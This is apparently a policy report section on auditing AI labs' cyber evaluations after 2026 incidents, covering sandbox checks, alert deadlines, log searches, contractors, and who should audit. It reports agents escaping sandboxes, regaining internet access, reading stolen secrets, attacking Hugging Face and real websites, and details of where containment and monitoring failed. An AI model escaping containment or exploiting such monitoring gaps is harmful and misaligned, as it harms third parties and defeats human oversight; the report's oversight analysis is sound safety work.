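Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the sandbox before each evaluation. By default, the sandbox should have no outside connection except to the model. An auditor would need the dated result of an attempt to reach outside addresses from inside the sandbox. A written assurance would not be enough, because the tester may be mistaken.

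A connection test would probably not have caught OpenAI's problem, because the agents reached the internet through a shared server. After OpenAI rebuilt that server, three early attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed on 6 July, but agents were online again about 35 hours later.

Anthropic therefore also wants the tested model to try to escape its sandbox before the evaluation begins. Staff should supervise this rehearsal closely, keep the internet off, ideally run it inside a second sandbox, and tell the model to stop and report if it gets out. An evaluation may involve thousands of runs, so a short rehearsal could easily miss a rare escape. The auditor should ask how long the rehearsal lasted and whether it used the same model as the evaluation.

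OpenAI says it now uses technical controls to block high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, either directly or through another service. These workloads must run behind two independent network barriers, in virtual machines that separate them from the underlying computer. An auditor would have to check that a single stolen credential could not open both barriers. The auditor should also check which controls already work, because OpenAI describes some of the measures it lists under "Changes made" as still in development, including a tool for halting evaluations across the company.

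Checks on the task itself are harder. Anthropic asks testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI is adding a similar check. In some of AISI's July runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the permitted scope. But when a benchmark is built from real software flaws, nobody may know whether a particular flaw can be exploited. An auditor could accept such tasks if the tester limits how long agents work on them, though the limit may lower the scores of agents that need more time.

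### Alerts and the power to stop

OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag worrying activity in a model's reasoning or actions. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under that rule, the on-call staff who let the June run continue would have needed a reason to do so.

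On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and access keys, from OpenAI's own storage. A pause within 30 minutes of the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read them. However, OpenAI describes the 30-minute rule as part of its system for monitoring models' reasoning, while this alert came from a separate cybersecurity tool. An auditor should ask whether the same deadline applies to both.

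The auditor could also send a harmless test alert at night and time the response. Reading a sample of dismissed alerts would be just as useful. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer.

OpenAI claims, based on its own reconstruction, that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the breach of Hugging Face. It does not specify which activity would have triggered the page. The agents had regained internet access on 8 July, more than three days before they first extracted data from a Hugging Face production server.

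To verify the claim, an auditor would need the exact version of the monitor, the complete records from those days, and a large set of ordinary runs to measure false alarms. OpenAI improved its searches for this kind of behaviour with hindsight, so the auditor should also test the monitor on incidents its developers had not seen. Even a successful test would show only that the monitor would have paged staff, not that they would have stopped the run.

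Anthropic has built a monitor that responds if an agent tries to escape or unexpectedly gets online. It blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic reports that its live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its own incidents, and an audit should check that claim in the same way.

### Finding rare failures in the logs

Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. An auditor who also read only a sample would probably find no incidents. Irregular estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. At a rate of one in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 runs has less than a 10% chance of containing an incident. An auditor would have to read about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of finding one.

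An automated search of every run is more practical. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts, it first looked for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, which left 9.2 million for Claude to review. Anthropic's earlier search had missed an incident because it left out a whole set of runs, so the auditor would need an independent list of all runs to confirm that the search was complete. The auditor should also plant known failures among the transcripts to see whether the search finds them.

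### When the environment belongs to a contractor

An audit should cover contractors' test environments, because even a developer that manages its own sandboxes well may not know that a contractor's environment is open to the internet. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all compromised outside organisations during tests with the contractor Irregular. One of OpenAI's models attacked a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target. OpenAI learned of this from Irregular on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had reported its own findings to the contractor. An audit limited to OpenAI's infrastructure would have missed the attack.

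Other customers might not have known even then. Irregular declined on 7 August to say whether the same flaw had affected any of its other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

A commentary in SC Media proposes three contract terms to deal with this:

- The contractor keeps a dated record of each run, including the version of the environment, the network access actually in force, the targets, the model, its safeguards, and where the evidence is stored.
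- The contractor notifies every customer whose runs used a seriously faulty configuration, even if the fault came to light in somebody else's test.
- A customer can ask the contractor to check past runs against a fault discovered later.

These terms would have helped customers learn of the fault, but would not have prevented the intrusions. The record of network access would have to come from a measurement, because a record copied from the test plan would have shown the environment as offline. EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* reports that chief executive Dan Lahav said in November that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for the tests.

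Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and is expanding manual review of what models do. It plans to document each test's set-up with the customer, recheck environments and fictional names before every run, and agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts. It typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, so many of these checks would have to be automatic or happen before the customer's model arrives. In its statement, Irregular does not offer customers a right to have past runs checked.

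The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, who objected that Irregular gave no dates, named owners or verification criteria for its corrective measures. He added that rechecking names would address the cause only if the real domain had become relevant after Irregular designed the test, which the company did not make clear. An auditor would need those details before accepting that Irregular had fixed the problem.

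### Halting and restarting

| | OpenAI, 5 to 7 July | OpenAI, from 19 July | Anthropic, from 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the halt | Server outage and signs of a takeover | Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure | Transcripts suggesting internet access |
| What stopped | Cyber evaluations | ExploitGym, then all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | All cyber evaluations, and later some training environments |
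| Main changes | Rebuilt server, no shared credential for new workloads, known route blocked | Outgoing traffic blocked at first, package server removed, virtual machines required | Live blocking monitor, stronger isolation, rules for outside testers |
| Restart | 7 July, with the same models | Case by case, under restrictions | Internal tests after a brief pause, external tests after "several weeks" |

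OpenAI's first restart shows why an auditor should ask for the cause of a failure as well as proof of the repair. OpenAI had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the agents found another. Its second halt was much broader, and even lower-risk cyber evaluations could not resume automatically. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models. Six days later, it found and shut down another version. To confirm a halt, an auditor would need a complete list of model copies and the jobs using them.

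Anthropic had resumed internal and external tests by 31 August. Before resuming, it searched recent internal evaluations and found no escapes from its own sandboxes to outside systems. It did find several configuration errors that models had used, and it was still fixing them when it announced that testing had resumed. An auditor should ask which errors remained and why Anthropic considered it safe to restart with them.

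Anthropic also restarted cyber testing before it finished studying why its models behaved as they did. In a later simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30%. Waiting for models that never do this could stop cyber testing indefinitely, so restarting has to be justified mainly by containment and monitoring.

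Neither company says in its account who approved a restart. OpenAI says its new response protocol will clarify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve restoring them. Both companies set their own conditions for resuming and decided for themselves when they had met them.

### Accepted standards and matters of judgement

Some of these checks already have an accepted standard. When a company pays specialists to attack its own systems in a penetration test, both sides normally agree on targets, excluded systems, credentials, stop conditions and the handling of evidence, according to the SC Media commentary. Security auditors also have established ways to check access rights, network separation and logs. They could apply these methods to a cyber evaluation with few changes, as long as they treat the agent as a possible intruder.

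Guidance on isolating AI agents is newer. AISI has published *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a set of tools for this purpose, Anthropic has its rules for partners, and Irregular has promised a white paper on best practice. None of these is yet a standard that an auditor could hold every developer to.

The hardest questions still require judgement, such as how strong containment must be against a model that can find unknown flaws. Ajeya Cotra of METR told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. She wants minimum standards that apply equally to every developer.

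Until such standards exist, an auditor can at least check who made each judgement, what evidence they used, and whether they reviewed it when a more capable model arrived. AISI admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier models and did not revisit that decision quickly enough.

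## Should independent audits be compulsory, and who should carry them out?

An auditor can make these checks only if the developer agrees or the law requires it to. In 2026, almost all outside review of frontier developers depended on their consent, and Illinois' audit requirement does not begin until 2028. Governments could keep review voluntary, require regular audits, or require an investigation only after something has gone wrong.

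### Voluntary review

The Trump administration favours voluntary review. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", Formosa Deportiva reports, and the White House's September accord is voluntary. Developers' views are more mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host evaluators without waiting for a law, and xAI's Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella have expressed general support for the idea. But OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, and Anthropic would eventually like third parties to judge whether developers have shown their systems to be safe.

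The best argument for voluntary audits is that they can start sooner. Anthropic announced employee-like access for METR about a month after Amodei promised to host evaluators, whereas Illinois' audit requirement takes effect about 18 months after the governor signed it. A willing developer can also show evaluators things that legislators did not think to require.

The main objection to voluntary audits is that the developer decides whether and when they happen. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be most willing to commission a review when they expect a good result. Inviting scrutiny also exposes a company to legal and reputational risks that it could avoid by refusing.

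Supporters of voluntary audits can reply that customers and insurers will put financial pressure on AI companies to accept them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want governments to demand audits from the AI companies they buy from, and expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that use audited models. This pressure works best on products, and would have less effect on a model that OpenAI never meant to sell, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, unless buyers insisted on an audit of the whole company.

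### Compulsory audit

Illinois lawmakers have gone furthest, but California is moving in the same direction. Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, one setting standards for "independent verification organizations" and the other creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). He also asked a group of experts to advise by November on whether developers of the most powerful systems should have to host embedded evaluators.

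Many evaluators want firmer rules too. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, argues that all frontier developers should embed evaluators and that the conditions for doing so should be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced". Miles Brundage, who heads the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), signed it in a personal capacity.

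Brundage is also lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing*, which takes a position between voluntary and compulsory audit. It calls for wide participation and for governments to set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones. But none of its eight main recommendations is for a general legal duty to be audited.

The best argument for compulsory audits is that they reach developers who would never volunteer. They also stop careful companies from bearing a cost that their competitors avoid. Brundage and colleagues observe that many industries introduced strict outside checks only after a disaster. The United States made approval before sale compulsory for medicines after a drug killed more than 100 people in 1937. Aviation leaders, by contrast, supported a federal safety law in 1926 because they thought their industry could not reach its commercial potential without one.

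Critics can object that AI auditors have no agreed standard and that audits may become a formality. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. Level 1, the best current practice, relies heavily on information from the company. They count METR's review of an Anthropic sabotage report among the first examples of this level. At level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, the auditor sees more confidential material and depends less on the company's statements. Only at level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Neither level 3 nor level 4 is feasible yet, so a law passed now could not guarantee that a developer is telling its auditor the truth.

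However, a law could start with controls that auditors already know how to check, such as network isolation, log retention and the authority to stop a run. Legislators could add harder questions as methods improve. This approach would suit cyber evaluations because several of the 2026 failures involved such basic controls. An annual audit would still not be enough on its own. An auditor who visited OpenAI in January 2026 might have questioned the shared credentials, if agents were already using them, but could not have seen a message board that agents started in May.

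### Investigation after an incident

METR has argued in detail for investigating serious incidents, though it addressed developers more than legislators. A known failure gives investigators a specific question and a strong reason to ask for sensitive material, and companies that haven't had a serious failure face no extra burden. METR also reviews companies before anything has gone wrong.

The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar episodes. A deeper investigation could leave out part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The review at OpenAI in August fell well short of this. According to Charnock and colleagues, the outside team could not query the unreleased model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

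The weakness of this kind of investigation is that it begins only after someone has suffered harm and the harm has been noticed. A law could reduce this problem by also covering near misses, which Brundage and colleagues describe as frequent early warnings in safety-critical industries. If the alert of 27 June had triggered an investigation, outsiders could have been at OpenAI two weeks before the attack. But a full investigation is slow, so they would have helped only if they also had the power to have the run paused.

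Governments can combine approaches. A law could make a narrow audit compulsory, require an investigation after serious failures, and let developers offer evaluators more access than the legal minimum.

### Six possible auditors

An auditor needs the skill to judge a developer's controls and the independence to report what it finds. It also needs access to the evidence, a secure way to handle it, enough staff, and the legal power to compel access if the developer refuses.

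| Candidate | Skill | Independence | Access | Security | Power to compel | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Good on company controls; may need AI specialists | Limited, since the company employs it | Potentially complete | Strong; evidence can stay inside | Whatever the board grants | Depends on the company's budget |
| Paid evaluation contractors | High in hacking tests | Weak; developers are their customers | Set by contract | Uneven, as the 2026 incidents showed | None | Limited; deadlines are short |
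| Non-profit evaluators | High on model behaviour | Good on funding at METR; weaker on access | Deep where a developer agrees | Small organisations are tempting targets | None | Very small |
| Licensed private auditors | Good on controls; less tested on AI | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Set by law | Used to confidential records | Strong, if the law requires audits | Small now; could grow |
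| Government institutes | High at AISI | Free of developers' money, but not of politics | By agreement | Can use vetted staff and secure sites | None at AISI or CAISI | Limited by public budgets |
| Accident-investigation board | Would have to recruit it | High, if separate from the regulator | Broad, but only after a failure | Would need its own secure systems | Strong, if the law grants it | A small permanent staff |

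Gomez and colleagues argue for an internal audit team that checks the company's controls and reports directly to the board. The team could examine the model, the systems around it, or how managers make decisions. Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because new ways of getting past safeguards keep appearing. Findings about logging, access control and incident response stay useful longer, and those controls were among the ones that failed at OpenAI.

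In June 2026, an internal auditor with access to both OpenAI's research teams and its incident-response leaders might have told those leaders about the agents' message board. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that a major model appears roughly every 110 days, so annual audits would probably have been too infrequent. They also consider quarterly and continuous audits.

Independence is the harder problem, especially in a company dominated by its founder. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an employee lead the audit and bring in outside specialists. The EU's Code of Practice allows this, since it requires signatories to assign responsibility for checking their risk management but does not specify who does the checking. However, the public might never see the audit report and would then have to take its findings on trust.

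Contractors have skills that internal auditors often lack, including experience in breaking into systems. But Irregular built environments that failed, so it would be judging its own work if it audited those tests. Paying for an evaluation also creates a conflict of interest, as California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out to Jefferson Public Radio. The AI Evaluator Forum's rule against other significant commercial ties excludes a firm with a large consulting contract, but it apparently allows a firm whose income comes from evaluation fees, as long as the fees don't depend on the findings.

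Non-profits avoid some of this pressure but depend on developers for access, and METR admits that this dependence influenced its judgement calls on the Hugging Face report. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even when findings are unwelcome, but does not say where the money should come from.

Some evaluators also face political distrust. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Such ties could give a sceptical government a reason to ignore a finding even if it is correct. The Forum's answer is to embed several organisations with different views and let them publish their disagreements.

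In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues mainly recommend licensed private auditors. They doubt that governments can recruit enough specialists or keep up with the technology, and they do not want a single institution to control all AI oversight. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an audit firm's accreditation, based on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies in the United States.

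Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies that collapsed in accounting scandals, as warnings about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. AI auditors would find this dependence hard to avoid because there are only a few frontier developers. A regulator could reduce it by funding audits through a levy on developers and choosing the auditor itself. Large firms may, however, be able to expand faster than non-profits. Tom's Guide reports that Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

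A government institute does not need developers' fees, but without legal powers it depends on their goodwill much as METR does. AISI also runs tests of its own, and agents went out of scope in them. If it judged whether developers' tests were safe, it might hesitate to condemn a practice it used itself. AISI could still contribute its technical knowledge, but someone else should audit its tests.

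An accident-investigation board would have no such history to defend. But it would have little to do between serious incidents unless it also investigated near misses, and it could lose skilled staff to developers during quiet periods.

### The embedded-assessment proposal

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a plan, organised around seven questions, for putting independent evaluators inside frontier developers. It covers developers' internal use of AI, defined to include internal testing, so it would apply to many cyber evaluations.

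| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three, as a minimum |
| How should they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, with access equal to that of staff who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | Fixed period, flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
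| When should reviews take place? | When the developer chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Ongoing review, plus investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What should the contract cover? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
| What should the public learn? | Nothing, that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
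| Who should hear about serious concerns? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, a government body | A senior employee, then the board; a government body as a later addition |

Continuous review is the most important of these choices. If a review has a fixed end date, evaluators may run out of time just as they find something unexpected, and the developer may change its systems soon after they leave. Permanent evaluators can also test whether a fix works. During METR's March exercise, Anthropic took less than 24 hours to fix a bug that had left some agents' activity unmonitored.

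Auditors on site can also ask what a reassuring figure does not cover. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring of internal coding agents missed less than 0.1% of their traffic. But the monitors that read agents' reasoning did not run on the cyber evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. An auditor who could see every type of internal work would have had a good chance of spotting this gap.

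Developers could correct factual errors in the quarterly reports and remove sensitive information, but not findings that merely embarrassed them. Evaluators would keep editorial control and state whether a redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish its response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepted and reasons for rejecting the others. Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers should not have an exit clause that would let them block publication altogether.

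The narrowness of the redaction right depends on its wording. Charnock and colleagues compare their limits to Amodei's proposal, which lets a company remove commercially sensitive material. Anthropic cited commercial sensitivity to defend its heavy redactions in METR's research-speed report, and could do so again under a supposedly narrow right unless someone other than the developer can reject a request. The AI Evaluator Forum would also set a time limit on redactions, which would at least stop a developer from delaying a report indefinitely.

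Quarterly reports are too slow for an emergency, so evaluators also need a way to escalate concerns. They would first tell a designated senior employee, who would be formally responsible for the company's response. If the problem was very serious or remained unsolved, they would go to the board or another oversight body. Charnock and colleagues want government bodies to serve eventually as a last resort, but think this may be hard to arrange while assessments remain voluntary. They do not define when a concern is serious enough for each step. That decision would have been crucial in June 2026, when evaluators would have needed to reach someone with authority within hours.

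Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) supports the move away from testing only the finished model, arguing that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the facts support it. An evaluator waiting for a release would never have tested a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

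Apollo Research proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's specific safety claims. In a cyber evaluation, for example, a developer might claim that no agent can reach the internet, and an evaluator could test that directly. But Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

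The plan is least developed on sandboxes and agent permissions, where the July failures were most serious. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial in which embedded evaluators tested a developer's sandboxes and permissions, and they expect developers to be reluctant to reveal how these work. The plan also concentrates on the developer's own systems, so it would need to extend to contractors to catch a fault like the open connection at Irregular.

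### What access costs

The most common worry is that audits could expose trade secrets. Evaluators who work in a developer's offices may overhear conversations or see systems that have nothing to do with their review. Companies can limit this risk by supplying the laptops, recording what evaluators open and keeping them away from unrelated teams. They can also ask evaluators to wait before joining a competitor. But if a company supervises every conversation and inspects every note, staff may say less and readers may trust the findings less.

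Giving outside evaluators access to a model can also create a security risk. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2026 report by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, on the dangers of insecure third-party access. Attackers who took over an evaluator's access might be able to steal model weights, remove safety controls or plant hidden weaknesses. The risk is greatest when evaluators connect remotely and can see or change a model's internals. Working on site reduces it because the evidence need not leave the building. This is a reason both to embed evaluators on site and to audit the evaluators' security.

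Courts can also order the disclosure of confidential findings. In 2020 a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Developers may therefore resist written findings, even when they welcome the advice. An agreement can require evaluators to warn the developer of a legal demand for the findings and ask the court for confidential treatment, but it cannot override a court order.

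Reviews also take up staff time and could delay a release. Charnock and colleagues expect the burden to be modest, partly because setting up an evaluator is like setting up a new employee. Evaluators can test early versions of a model while training continues. Failures also cause delay: OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody has yet published a comparison of the burden of reviews with that of failures.

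The shortage of qualified people may be the biggest constraint on compulsory audits. An organisation that moves its best staff into one company's offices has fewer left to test other companies' models. Krywko adds in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, so hiring alone will not solve the problem. A law that immediately required a full embedded assessment of every developer would probably lead to long queues or weak reviews.

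### Lessons from banks, reactors and aircraft

Bank supervision is a close model for continuous review. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency keeps examiners permanently on site at the largest banks it supervises, those with more than $500 billion in assets. Some senior examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they have supervised. Charnock and colleagues draw on both practices.

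Bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change, and they can measure its capital against detailed rules. Embedded AI evaluators have no such powers and few such rules. Even with these advantages, bank supervision can fail. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. An AI evaluator who could only recommend changes would have even less power to get problems fixed.

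The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. They get to know the plant and can turn up where the operator does not expect them. This would be harder at an AI developer, which can change its models and monitoring within days and start a cyber evaluation without anyone's permission, whereas a reactor changes slowly and its operator needs a licence to run it. Two inspectors also could not watch tens of thousands of agents themselves, so they would have to rely on automated monitors and test whether those monitors worked.

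Inspectors can also get used to what they see. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's steel lid. The damage had grown for years while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating evaluators, or having colleagues who work outside the developer review their findings.

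Air-accident investigation separates finding causes from regulating the industry. The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. A similar rule might make AI developers more candid, but it should still let victims use the underlying evidence. People who investigate AI incidents have an advantage over air-accident investigators, because they can restart a model from the middle of a recorded run, as Anthropic did.

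The comparison with plane crashes is limited because an AI intrusion can go unnoticed for months and the records may be incomplete, whereas a crash is hard to miss and airliners carry recorders built to survive it. METR and Redwood estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts they received from OpenAI, because test environments had reset or runs had ended early. Aviation regulators also certify aircraft before they fly, rather than relying on investigation alone. Brundage and colleagues blame the Boeing 737 MAX disasters partly on letting the manufacturer do too much of that checking itself.

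### Dividing the work

No candidate meets all the criteria, but their weaknesses differ enough for them to cover for one another.

| Body | Main duty | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | Check containment and alerts throughout each testing programme | Reports to the board, not to research managers |
| Licensed private auditors | Check basic controls against a legal minimum, at developers and contractors | The regulator chooses them |
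| Embedded non-profit evaluators | Review monitoring and model behaviour continuously; publish quarterly reports | The developer cannot end the arrangement because of a finding |
| Evaluation contractors | Test models; try to break out of sandboxes | Never audit an environment they built |
| Government institutes | Develop methods and advise the regulator | Accept outside audits of their own tests |
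| Regulator | License auditors, receive reports, order a pause | Does not investigate its own decisions |
| Investigation board | Examine serious incidents and near misses | Does not license or fine anyone |

This arrangement needs a regulator because the other bodies mostly find problems, and someone must be able to make a developer fix them. Legislators could build it in stages, starting with the compulsory check of basic controls and a small investigation unit. The unit could borrow specialists from institutes and non-profits that had no part in the test under investigation. Embedded evaluators could continue by agreement while they work out how to test sandboxes safely.

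The investigation unit should also cover tests run by contractors and government institutes. Otherwise, a developer could move its riskiest evaluations to an organisation that nobody audits. After the incidents at Irregular, such a unit could have investigated the shared environment once and reported its findings to every customer.

Several bodies could easily burden a developer with the same requests. The licensed auditor could prevent this by verifying the logs and connection tests once and sharing the results with the other bodies in confidence. Embedded evaluators would then have more time for questions that have no standard test, such as whether an agent that finds a way out of its sandbox will use it.
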